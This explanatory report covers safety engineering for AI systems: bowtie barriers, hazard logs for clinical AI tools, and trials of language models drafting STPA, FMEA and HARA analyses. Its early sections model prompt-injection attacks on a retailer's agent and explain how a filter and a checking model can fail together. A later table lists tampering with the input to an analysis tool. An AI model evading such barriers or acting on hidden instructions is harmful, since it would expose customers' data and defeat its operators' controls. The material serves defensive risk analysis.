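Lee and colleagues conclude that developers often make agents safer by making them less autonomous and flexible, which also makes them less useful. Twelve developers described this trade-off. It matters for an agent that has to handle unexpected requests, but the retailer's agent is only slightly less useful if it cannot delete a thousand records at once.

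The developers all worked for one company and already had experience reducing risks, so other developers may have fewer controls. Lee and colleagues used the bowties to guide the interviews, but did not inspect the controls or test whether drawing the diagram led anyone to a better control. Some of the risks that developers ranked, such as "lack of AI agent transparency", are lasting conditions rather than events, so they have no single moment to place at the center of a bowtie.

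### When one failure defeats two barriers

Suppose the retailer's agent receives two messages with hidden instructions every hour. The filter stops 90% of them and the checking model, tested separately, stops 80%. If their failures are independent, the number of top events per hour is

2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or about one a day. If the checking model fails whenever the filter does, the number is

2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2,

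or one every five hours. The checking model still recognises 80% of all the attacks in the second case, but only ones that the filter would have stopped anyway.

The team can find out which case it is in by testing the checking model on attacks that got past the filter. If both models miss the same wording, the team could replace the checking model with a database rule that opens only the logged-in customer's record, however persuasive the message is. The 90% will also fall as attackers learn from their failed attempts.

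Frempong-Kore and colleagues found the same weakness in their dam. The bowtie showed intrusion detection, checks on sensor data and operators' alarms as separate barriers, but all of them relied on the same network. An attacker with access to that network could report a low water level and silence the alarms while the reservoir filled. They recommend a separate way to check the level, such as a physical gauge. The threat is realistic. In April 2025, attackers used a weak password to open the gates of a Norwegian dam for four hours, although nobody was hurt.

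*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a layout much like a bowtie but adds a category for the logs, identity checks and shared records that other controls need. This makes some shared weaknesses easier to see. If the link alarm and the approval step both depend on one activity log, the team should include the log in the diagram and ask what happens when it stops working. Managers can also weaken several barriers at once, for instance by postponing every test to meet a deadline. Analysts use FRAM to look for this kind of slow decline in safeguards.

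### Updating the probabilities while a vehicle runs

A barrier's reliability can also change from minute to minute. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe software that recalculates a bowtie's probabilities while an autonomous vehicle is running. They tested it mainly on a simulated car. In that car's bowtie, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the road, and the top event is the car approaching one of them too fast. The preventive barrier is a neural network that steers and slows the car using its cameras. The recovery barrier is an emergency brake that uses radar, and the consequence is a collision.

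To estimate how well a barrier works in a given condition, such as a blurred camera, they simulated one threat at a time and counted how often the barrier failed. If it failed in *k* of *n* runs, the estimated probability that it works is

1 − (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

For example, 11 failures in 48 runs would give 1 − 12/50 = 0.76. Adding 1 to the failures and 2 to the runs keeps the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1 when there are few runs. As the car drives, monitors report blur, blocked lenses and unfamiliar images. ReSonAte combines the probabilities for the reported conditions and multiplies along the bowtie to get an expected number of collisions per minute.

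In 608 simulated runs, the estimates rose and fell with the actual number of collisions, though they were too high when they exceeded one a minute. Hartsell and colleagues compared them with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over the same runs. This was a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that average in advance. The logarithm of the probability of the observed collisions was −709.8 with the changing estimates and −740.7 with the fixed rate. They call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of the ratio, which is about 26 trillion. This is very strong evidence that the risk changes with conditions, although the gain in predicting any single run is modest, averaging only about 5%.

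The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it depends on lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. In a second example, an underwater vehicle lost power in one thruster, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%, then fell to 15% after the vehicle adjusted its other thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked those figures against many runs.

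ReSonAte assumes that barriers share no causes of failure beyond the conditions it monitors. That is plausible for a camera and a radar, but would be hard to defend for the retailer's two language models. The method also needs data on many failures. The simulated car crashed often, but a car fit for sale would crash so rarely that random simulations would produce very little of this data, as Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge.

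### Keeping the barriers working

Most companies will update their bowties by testing the barriers at intervals. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2013), from PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, treats this as continuous work that begins with choosing the barriers. Each barrier needs an owner, a standard it must meet, a test interval, and a response for when it isn't working. The retailer's plan might look like this.

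| Barrier | Owner | Performance standard | Test interval | Response when it is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hidden instructions | Security lead | Stops at least 90% of test attacks | Weekly and after every model update | Agent can neither delete nor send records |
| Approval of large deletions | Customer service manager | Employees reject at least 95% of planted bad requests | Ten planted requests a week | No deletions of more than 20 records |
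| Backups | Database engineer | Restores any record within an hour | Weekly | Agent cannot delete records |
| Cancellable links | Security lead | Staff cancel a link within 30 minutes of its being sent | Monthly drill, sometimes at night | Agent cannot send records |

The owner is the first column to fill in and may be the hardest. Fifteen of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that they considered outside their role. One developer's agent relied on another team's tool, and that team did not consider it a priority to fix a vulnerability in the tool.

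The test interval has to suit the performance standard. By the 3/*n* rule, employees would have to reject 60 planted requests in a row to show that they catch at least 95%, which takes six weeks at ten a week. When a barrier fails without anyone noticing, the fault lasts half the interval on average before a test reveals it. If the backups develop one such fault a year, the retailer will be without a usable backup for about 15 days a year with monthly tests, or three or four days with weekly tests.

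A test also has to cover the whole barrier. SINTEF's *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* distinguishes technical, organisational and operational elements. For large deletions, these would be the software that holds the request, the employee with authority to reject it, and the act of checking it. A test that only confirms that the software holds the request does not show whether the employee reads it.

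SnSD Consultants suggest rating each barrier as effective, degraded or ineffective, and counting it as degraded if a test is overdue. The rule about overdue tests is sensible, because otherwise a team could keep a barrier rated effective by not testing it. The company should also agree in advance on what to do when a barrier degrades or fails, because if the filter fails during a busy week, people will find reasons to leave the agent running.

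### One event and straight lines

A bowtie assumes that causes lead to a single event along separate lines. Koessler and Schuett therefore consider it unsuitable for risks with complex interactions, such as competition between AI companies. Even the retailer's agent doesn't fit perfectly. Restoring a backup can bring back records that customers had asked the company to delete, so a recovery barrier for one problem can cause another. If approvals take too long, employees may raise the limit from 20 records to 500. An agent could also reveal a customer list gradually, in answers that each look harmless, with no clear moment when the company lost control.

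Drawing several bowties helps when there are several distinct events, but not when one barrier affects another. The team needs STPA or a similar method to find effects between barriers. Koessler and Schuett note that bowties often record what people already know rather than produce new knowledge. Frempong-Kore and colleagues used HAZOP to find deviations, then put them on the left of the bowtie as threats.

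The main argument for bowties is that engineers, operators and managers can all read them. The sources mostly assert this rather than test it, though Lee and colleagues were able to include the exercise in an hour-long interview, which is some support. Being easy to read is also a danger if the diagram is wrong, because a row of boxes looks reassuring whether or not the barriers work. Marking each barrier with its owner and the date of its last successful test would make it harder to overlook one that doesn't work. But the company should be careful who sees this version, since an attacker could use it to choose which barriers to try first.

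## From hazards to requirements and hazard logs, with health AI as the example

The retailer could test its filter for hidden instructions because someone had set a numerical standard for it. Most hazards start without such a standard. The team has to turn each one into a constraint on the system, then into requirements that a tester can check, and record the results in a hazard log. For example, health organisations in England are supposed to keep such logs for their software, and researchers have published the safety requirements and test results for an AI system that recommends drug doses.

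### Writing a requirement that a tester can check

Suppose a general practice uses a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. One hazard is that a patient's record lacks a drug allergy the patient mentioned. A clinician who relies on the record may then prescribe the drug. The safety constraint is the inverse of the hazard, so the record must contain every drug allergy a patient mentions.

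A requirement such as "the model shall be accurate" is too vague to control a hazard. A note that gets 39 of 40 facts right is 97.5% accurate, even if the missing fact is a penicillin allergy. A tester also wouldn't know which patients to include, how many errors are too many, or what the software should do about an error.

A better requirement names a population, a condition, a threshold and a response, as in this example: "In adults' consultations, when the patient mentions a drug allergy, the draft note shall include it at least 99% of the time, for both native and non-native speakers of English. If the transcript contains an allergy that the note lacks, the software shall not save the note until the clinician has addressed the omission." The first sentence applies to the model, and the second to the software around it.

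The threshold determines the size of the test. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 consultations without an omission would show with 95% confidence that the tool omits fewer than 1% of allergies. In a test of 1,000 consultations, the tool could omit at most four allergies and still meet the limit at that confidence level. The patient has to mention an allergy in every one of these consultations. If only one in 50 patients does, a random sample of 1,000 consultations would contain about 20 usable ones, so the maker would probably have to stage the consultations with actors.

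### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for adults in intensive care with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. For every four-hour period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it if the patient was alive after 90 days and penalizing it if not, so a dangerous dose brought no penalty if the patient survived.

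Critics soon objected that the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors for patients whose blood pressure was normal. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that it could have learned some incorrect decisions and was not ready for clinical use.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) then gave it explicit safety requirements. They followed AMLAS, a method for linking the hazards of a whole system to requirements on its learned components. Doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so the researchers used expert opinion and the literature to define four decisions that looked clearly dangerous. In this table, blood pressure is the average pressure in the arteries. Venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to whether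 the patient has too little fluid or too much. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg of vasopressor per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
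| Blood pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Blood pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of excess fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The researchers retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous decision in the doctors' records, a figure they found by trial and error. The doctors made a dangerous decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points. The original model did so at 20,079 and the retrained model at 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

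More than half of that improvement existed before the retraining, which removed only 1,150 dangerous decisions. The remaining dangerous decisions make up 1.9% of all decision points, but at most decision points the patient was in none of the four conditions. The conditions occurred at no more than 158,028 points, so the retrained model still made a dangerous decision in at least 12% of the cases where it could have. A penalty makes the model less likely to make such decisions but doesn't rule them out. Software outside the model, like the rules for the calendar agent, could block them.

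But blocking them all might be a mistake. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and more often in patients who were otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors tolerated it deliberately, and that the data probably included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. The requirements specify a condition and a dose, but they therefore cover too broad a population. They also lack an acceptable error rate and a response. A sensible response would be to withhold the recommendation and ask the doctor to decide.

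Festor and colleagues conclude that the model became safer without performing much worse. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but the lower figure includes the new penalties, so the two are not comparable. They did not assess whether avoiding the four decisions would have improved patients' outcomes.

Each of the four requirements also applies to a single decision. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, pointed out that such models choose a vasopressor dose from the patient's current state alone. The dose can then jump between periods, and *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark for these models, notes that abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. To prevent this, a requirement must limit the difference between consecutive doses. A test that checks each dose separately would not detect a violation.

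Later researchers have built safety limits into the training method itself. Yan and Shen (2025) added a constraint based on medical knowledge of safe physiological limits, and estimated 78% lower mortality than under the doctors' decisions. That estimate comes from historical records, and the estimation method probably accounts for much of such a large effect. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence in this field is still retrospective. It concludes that decision support is appropriate at this stage, but that unsupervised use would require stronger evidence.

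### The English standards and ISO 14971

In England, two standards govern the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both organisations must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician with training in digital safety, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case that draws on the log. One DCB0129 safety case can serve every customer, but each hospital needs its own DCB0160 assessment, because staff, workflows and connected systems differ.

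Makers of medical devices also follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains why a maker may need to follow both.

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Maker of health software | Organisation using the software | Maker of a medical device |
| Harm it covers | Harm to patients | Harm to patients | Harm to patients, users and the environment |
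| Clinical safety officer | Required | Required | Not required, but a suitable clinician takes part |
| What the maker must share | Safety case report | Not applicable | Remaining risks only |

The last row matters because a maker can transfer a control to the user. For example, the maker of the note-writing tool might assume that clinicians will enter allergies by hand. Under DCB0129, the maker has to tell the practice about this assumption, and the practice then has to make sure that clinicians do so.

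The current versions of both DCB standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately cover the risks of AI. In 11 focus groups in 2025, makers, health providers and safety officers wanted the standards to remain mandatory but said the means of enforcing them were insufficient. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

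Health bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the present versions, although these are called mandatory. Parliament has since changed the general duty to "must comply" and allowed it to cover software suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers for future versions.

### Whether a note-writing tool is a medical device

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, settled part of this question in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The MHRA does not class a tool as a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. It does class a tool that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself as a device.

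BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that summarising involves judging what matters, so an omission can affect treatment. It also objects that two similar tools could face different rules because their makers market them differently. The MHRA's own examples confirm this. In one, a summarising tool becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis", even though what it does hasn't changed.

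The practical loss is smaller than the dispute might suggest, because NHS England previously required suppliers on its register to hold only Class I device status, the lowest class, which needs no outside certification. But device makers must also report serious incidents to the MHRA and monitor their products after sale. Without those duties, safety depends more on the DCB standards, which apply to digital products in the health service whether or not they are devices.

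NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists the omission of critical information as one of the hazards of these tools. It requires a hazard log, a safety case and clinicians' approval of every output, and calls for organisations to monitor performance independently of the maker. It also warns that the tools may work less well for people who have some accents or speech disorders, or who speak English as a second language.

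### One row of a hazard log

This is how the practice might record the missing allergy. The figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Record lacks a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Cause | Model leaves the allergy out of the summary, or mishears the name of the drug |
| Effect | Clinician prescribes the drug; patient has a severe reaction and may die |
| Controls | (1) Software blocks a note that lacks an allergy found in the transcript. (2) Clinician asks about allergies and types the answer into the allergy list. (3) Clinician reads the note |
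| Evidence | Draft notes omitted 4 allergies in 1,000 staged consultations; control 1 caught 3. Clinicians followed control 2 in 180 of 200 audited consultations. Nobody has measured control 3 |
| Owner | Practice's clinical safety officer; maker's safety officer for control 1 |
| Residual risk | Possible death if the tool mishears the drug and the clinician skips control 2; about one missing allergy every 17 years |
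| Status | Open: only 100 of the staged patients were not native speakers of English |
| Reopen if | Model, template or microphone changes; anyone reports a missing allergy; an audit finds control 2 below 90%; another clinic starts using the tool |

The one omission that control 1 did not catch was a misheard drug name. The transcript was wrong too, so the software had nothing to compare the note with. If patients mention allergies in 600 consultations a year, the expected number of allergies missing from the record is

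600 × 1/1,000 × 20/200 = 0.06 a year.

This assumes that clinicians are no more likely to skip control 2 when the tool mishears. It also relies on a single uncaught omission, so the true rate could be nearly five times as high. Even so, a practice might reasonably accept the risk, while the maker might not, because it should expect 60 missing allergies a year if 1,000 similar practices use the tool. A cell in a risk matrix would not show that difference.

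The row stays open because the requirement covers people who are not native speakers. The tool omitted none of their allergies in 100 consultations, but that is only enough to show that the omission rate is below about 3%. The maker needs at least 200 more consultations.

### Tracing in both directions

Each hazard needs a link to its constraint, and from there to the requirements, tests and results. Reviewers can follow the links forward to find hazards with no requirement and requirements nobody has tested, or backward to find why a test or feature exists. If clinicians complain that control 1 interrupts them and a developer proposes removing it, the developer can trace it back to the missing allergy and find the evidence that it caught three of four omissions.

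When the model is updated, every row whose evidence depends on its output should be reopened, even if the row seems unrelated to the change, because retraining can alter behaviour anywhere. The maker can replay the same 1,000 recordings through the new version and compare the results case by case, since a fall in omissions from four to three could still include new failures. For example, all three patients might be non-native speakers whose allergies the old version had recorded. The audit of control 2 remains valid for now, but it needs repeating after a few months because clinicians who find the new version reliable may stop typing in allergies themselves.

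The practice can reopen the rows in its own hazard log only if it knows about the update. NHS England's joint letter to health service leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), therefore asks for contracts that let organisations check performance and manage changes, including changes to the AI model. The MHRA wants makers to consider at every change whether the product has become a medical device.

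### How logs go wrong

A common weak entry in a hazard log is a row whose only control is "training". It is easy to write and fits almost any hazard, but a clinician who knows that the tool can omit allergies may still miss an omission at the end of a long day. The MHRA and the US military's MIL-STD-882 both rank safer design above warnings, and training belongs with the warnings. A reviewer can ask what will happen when a trained person makes the mistake anyway. If the log doesn't cover that case, the row needs another control.

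Teams also close rows too early, often after agreeing to build a control but before testing it. A closed row should name the test, its result, the date and the version of the model. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, calls for a log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring, with timestamps or version control. Dates also help customers outside the team see when to ask about later changes. For example, the software company Medicus publishes its safety case, hazard log and test traceability report in *Clinical Safety Case*, with files dated late 2022.

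Many organisations have no such documents. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 health service organisations in England. The replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital products, with each product counted once for every organisation that used it. Where organisations supplied the relevant figures, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had them under neither.

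About three-quarters lacked evidence of the maker's safety case, so staff may never have learned which controls the maker relied on them to carry out. One organisation wrote that it did not request the safety case when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default".

These figures cover all digital products, not just AI, and come from the organisations' own records. A product without documents may still be safe. A council of safety officers has argued that old systems with years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can remain hidden for years, and cite an error in one version of the QRISK2 risk calculator that went undiscovered for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. Trouble-free use is even weaker evidence of safety for a model that its maker keeps updating.

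The study counted safety cases without judging their quality, and it mentions some that were lightly edited templates, copies from other organisations or out of date. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Still, 13 organisations reported that every product they used had both safety cases, including one with 50 products.

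## Using language models to carry out the analysis

A hazard analysis of even a small system can need more rows than a team has time to write. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an STPA of five components with 20 control actions. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action can have four types of loss scenario, so the team might have to write 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Language models can produce that much text in minutes, and researchers have been testing whether it includes the important hazards.

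### Tasks and ways of working

Researchers have asked language models to propose hazards, list unsafe control actions, write loss scenarios, fill in and score FMEA tables, and link each hazard to its losses and requirements. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on such uses. FMEA was the most common subject, with 29 papers, while STPA had ten. Thirty-eight papers relied mainly on prompting, and another 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them.

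The simplest approach is a single prompt that asks for the whole analysis. The analyst can instead request one step at a time and correct each answer before going on. Some tools retrieve passages from manuals and past analyses and add them to the prompt. For example, *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes an assistant connected to a shared database of failure modes from several FMEAs. But past analyses can be hard to reuse because FMEA documents often use inconsistent terms, as Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*.

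A pipeline fixes the order of the steps and the points where a person must approve the results. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a pipeline for *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), in which engineers identify hazardous events and rate their risk. Carmakers use HARA, but the article's examples are heavy machinery and robots that share a workspace with people. The tool turns a short description of the system into requirements, which an engineer reviews before the tool proposes hazards and then suggests risk ratings. This review should keep misunderstandings from carrying over into the later steps. The article reports no test results.

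### Early experiments with STPA

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it identified with those in published analyses by human experts. With a single prompt, ChatGPT found some new unsafe actions but missed some that the experts had found. When prompted separately for each step, it found all of the experts' unsafe actions and some new ones. The longest list came from a dialogue in which experts examined each answer before writing the next prompt.

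ChatGPT and the experts produced that last result together, and no second group of experts had the same extra time without ChatGPT. The published analysis of the brake was also a weak baseline. It lists only four unsafe actions for the brake command, and one of them, "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard", has no context, so an engineer could not turn it into a useful constraint.

The study also compared prompt wordings on 38 control actions in the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than a general instruction to act as a safety expert. An analyst may therefore have to choose between a higher share of correct answers and a larger number of them.

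In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. ChatGPT's answers were generally more complete and followed the requested format more closely. Neither model used systems thinking or built on its own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious weakness when carrying out STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

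Raeisdanaei and colleagues left the losses, hazards and control structure to people. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from the *STPA Handbook* and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) as correct and useful.

The second figure is hard to believe. The prompt included a few hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which is unrelated to an aircraft's brakes. The study defines a scenario as incorrect if it does not concern the system or its surroundings, yet the reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful. Counting them as incorrect would cut the score to 54%, although a few of these hazards, such as a vehicle coming too close to terrain,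 could apply to an aircraft.

The same model did better at trace links. It judged 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook and found every link in the handbook, plus some extra ones. At least one of the extra links was right, since the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation should be linked to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". However, the handbook is public, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training.

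Martins, da Silva and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents that describe how people will operate an aircraft system (*Improving System Safety in Aviation*, October 2025). About 80% of what it extracted was right, and it found about 81% of what it should have. A second model checks the extracted sentences for errors. AI generated 99 of the 134 documents, so the scores may not hold for the longer, messier documents that engineers write.

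### New failure modes in a radiotherapy planner

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* has a more demanding reference standard. It examines the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that outlines organs and plans cancer treatment. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the tool, and the later one listed 290 failure modes. A team that knew the tool well then used four language models to look for failure modes the experts had missed.

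The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Most were minor, but three scored above the study's threshold for high risk. In the worst of these, staff skip a quality check because they assume that the software or a colleague has already done it. Two hospitals in South Africa agreed that this could happen, though both said they had procedures to prevent it.

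This is good evidence that models can add to a finished analysis, but it is less clear that the additions came from using models rather than from the extra review, because no similar team spent the same time looking again without them. The most serious finding also resembles one from the 2022 FMEA, in which staff omitted checks because they trusted the automated plan too much. The team's rejections were not always obviously right either. It dismissed "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful, although reluctance to speak up could let a bad plan through.

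The models were poor at scoring. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts. When comparing two randomly chosen failure modes, the models and the experts agreed on which was riskier about 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

### Nine models on automotive hazard records

Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of a HARA for autonomous vehicles as they could and still considered expert review crucial. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the 3,000 cases in a collection of HARA records from industrial projects. In every case a car accelerates when it shouldn't, but the traffic and weather vary. The models had to describe the hazardous event and then rate how severe it would be, how often the situation arises,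 and how easily people could avoid harm. A fixed table turns those ratings into a safety level, from "no special measures" through A to D.

Wu and colleagues scored the safety levels on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. The best model scored 0.26. A few simple rules, such as rating severity by the difference in speed between two vehicles, scored 0.17 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made a dangerous error more common. They rated 41% of events at levels A to C as needing no special measures, up from 15%.

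Many errors came from misjudging how easily a driver could avoid the harm. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this easy to control and assigned level B, but the model rated it very hard to control, which produced level D.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards plausibly but rate them badly, which overstates how well the models describe hazards. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but on a scale from 0 to 1, none scored above 0.20 for matching the engineers' account of how the event unfolds. Some of the mismatches may be unfair to the models. In one example, a model lost credit for calling the road straight when the engineers had described it as downhill. The scenario printed in the paper gives the speeds and the distance but does not mention a slope.

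### STPA for ordinary developers

Most software teams have no safety engineer and would not start an STPA. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose a modified version that is practical for such teams. It covers indirect stakeholders and everyday losses as well as deaths and injuries. Many apps have few safeguards to analyse, so the team first uses the hazards to design some, then looks for unsafe control actions. A language model makes suggestions at each step, and the developers choose among them.

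Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o to list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard that the developers of a simple chatbot could easily overlook was that the app might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions.

The two dollars do not cover the developers' time. Reading 1,159 hazards at one a minute would take more than 19 hours, and merging them first means trusting the model not to hide a serious hazard under a vague description. Several of the 50 hazards are really missing features, such as a central dashboard. Hong and colleagues worked through three hazards in detail, about personalisation, monitoring and consent, but left out the dangerous trail, the hazard most likely to kill someone. They chose the three to illustrate the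 method, but a busy team could make the same omission by accident. Hong and colleagues also warn that developers without safety training may do a superficial analysis.

### STPA of the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can cause harm if engineers rely on a bad draft. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues applied STPA to such a tool, which they had built. The controllers in their analysis include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer. This table pairs some of the hazards they found with the safeguards they added.

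| Hazard | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Nobody logs a call to the model | Tool records every call, with a digital fingerprint of the prompt and the answer |
| Results come from different versions of the model | Tool records the model, version and settings for each run |
| Someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis | Tool treats the description as untrusted and records its fingerprint |
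| Tool emails a report that still contains errors | Tool blocks the email until someone fixes the errors or writes down a reason to send it |

An engineer who knows the system still has to read the description to check that it was right from the start, because a fingerprint only shows whether someone changed the description between runs.

The tool also creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed. The table can still be incomplete, because a controller missing from the diagram gets no entries. In one test, a model's answers for eight entries were cut off, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". It logged the problem, but an entry marked that way gets no safety constraint, so "unanswered" would be a safer label.

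Tetteh and colleagues derived eight rules for governing such tools from their analysis, then checked whether models analysing the tool would arrive at the same rules. A pair of strong models covered all eight, but their instructions already contained the rules. A weaker pair that was not given the rules still covered nearly five of the eight on average, which is better evidence that the hazards follow from the tool's design. The team scored the answers by keyword search, and no safety engineers have independently assessed the results.

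### What the usual measures reward

Most of these studies score a model by its agreement with an expert list, which gives no credit for real hazards that the experts missed. If experts list 40 hazards, a tool that finds 36 of them and nothing else scores 90%. A tool that finds 30 of them, plus six real hazards that the experts missed, scores only 75%, and a strict scorer would also count those six as errors. The radiotherapy study avoided this problem by removing known failure modes and judging only the new ones.

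Counting hazards is also a poor way to judge a model's analysis. With the same descriptions and instructions, Tetteh and colleagues' tool found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system with one model and 183 with another. Nobody knows how many in either list are real or important. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also used a language model to generate its roughly 250 loss scenarios for the coding agent, and a second instance of the model to sort them into types. The paper warns that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and presents the results as candidates.

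Expert ratings have a different weakness, because reviewers may accept text that merely sounds right. Reviewers who knew STPA accepted the satellite scenario. Automation bias could make this worse in practice, when a reviewer has hundreds of rows to approve before a deadline.

### A fair trial

A fair trial would randomly assign teams to work with or without the tool and give all teams the same documents and the same number of hours, including time spent reviewing the tool's output. They should analyze a system that could not have been in any model's training data. Assessors who don't know which teams used the tool would then compare each team's list of hazards with those that testing or use later confirmed.

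Waiting for accidents would take years, so the researchers could use a system whose faults were discovered after release but never made public, and give the teams only the documents that existed before release. They could also plant faults in a new design. The score should give more weight to serious hazards and also count false ones, since each takes time to investigate.

The trial should also check whether the teams with the tool find the same hazards. Suppose a system has 20 confirmed hazards. Two teams without the tool find 12 each and 17 between them. Two teams with it find 14 each but only 15 between them, because the model gives both much the same list. Each team with the tool finds more hazards, but an industry in which everyone used it could overlook more.

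None of the experiments described here comes close to this design. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan a better evaluation than most, on unpublished medical devices, and would not count a longer list of hazards as a success by itself. But they propose to compare only a simple prompt, a prompt with retrieval, and their full framework. They also need a comparison group of experts working without a model.

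### Dividing the work

For now, people should choose the losses, draw the control structure and write the first list of hazards themselves. A model can then look for what they missed, as in the radiotherapy study. Doing the work in this order also helps keep the team from settling too early on the model's ideas. Models can work through every combination of control action and type of unsafe action. They can also suggest missing trace links, which a person can check quickly.

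People should also rate the risks, before seeing any scores from a model. The radiotherapy team did this. Its results and those of Wu and colleagues suggest that relying on a model's ratings would often have led people to focus on the wrong risks.

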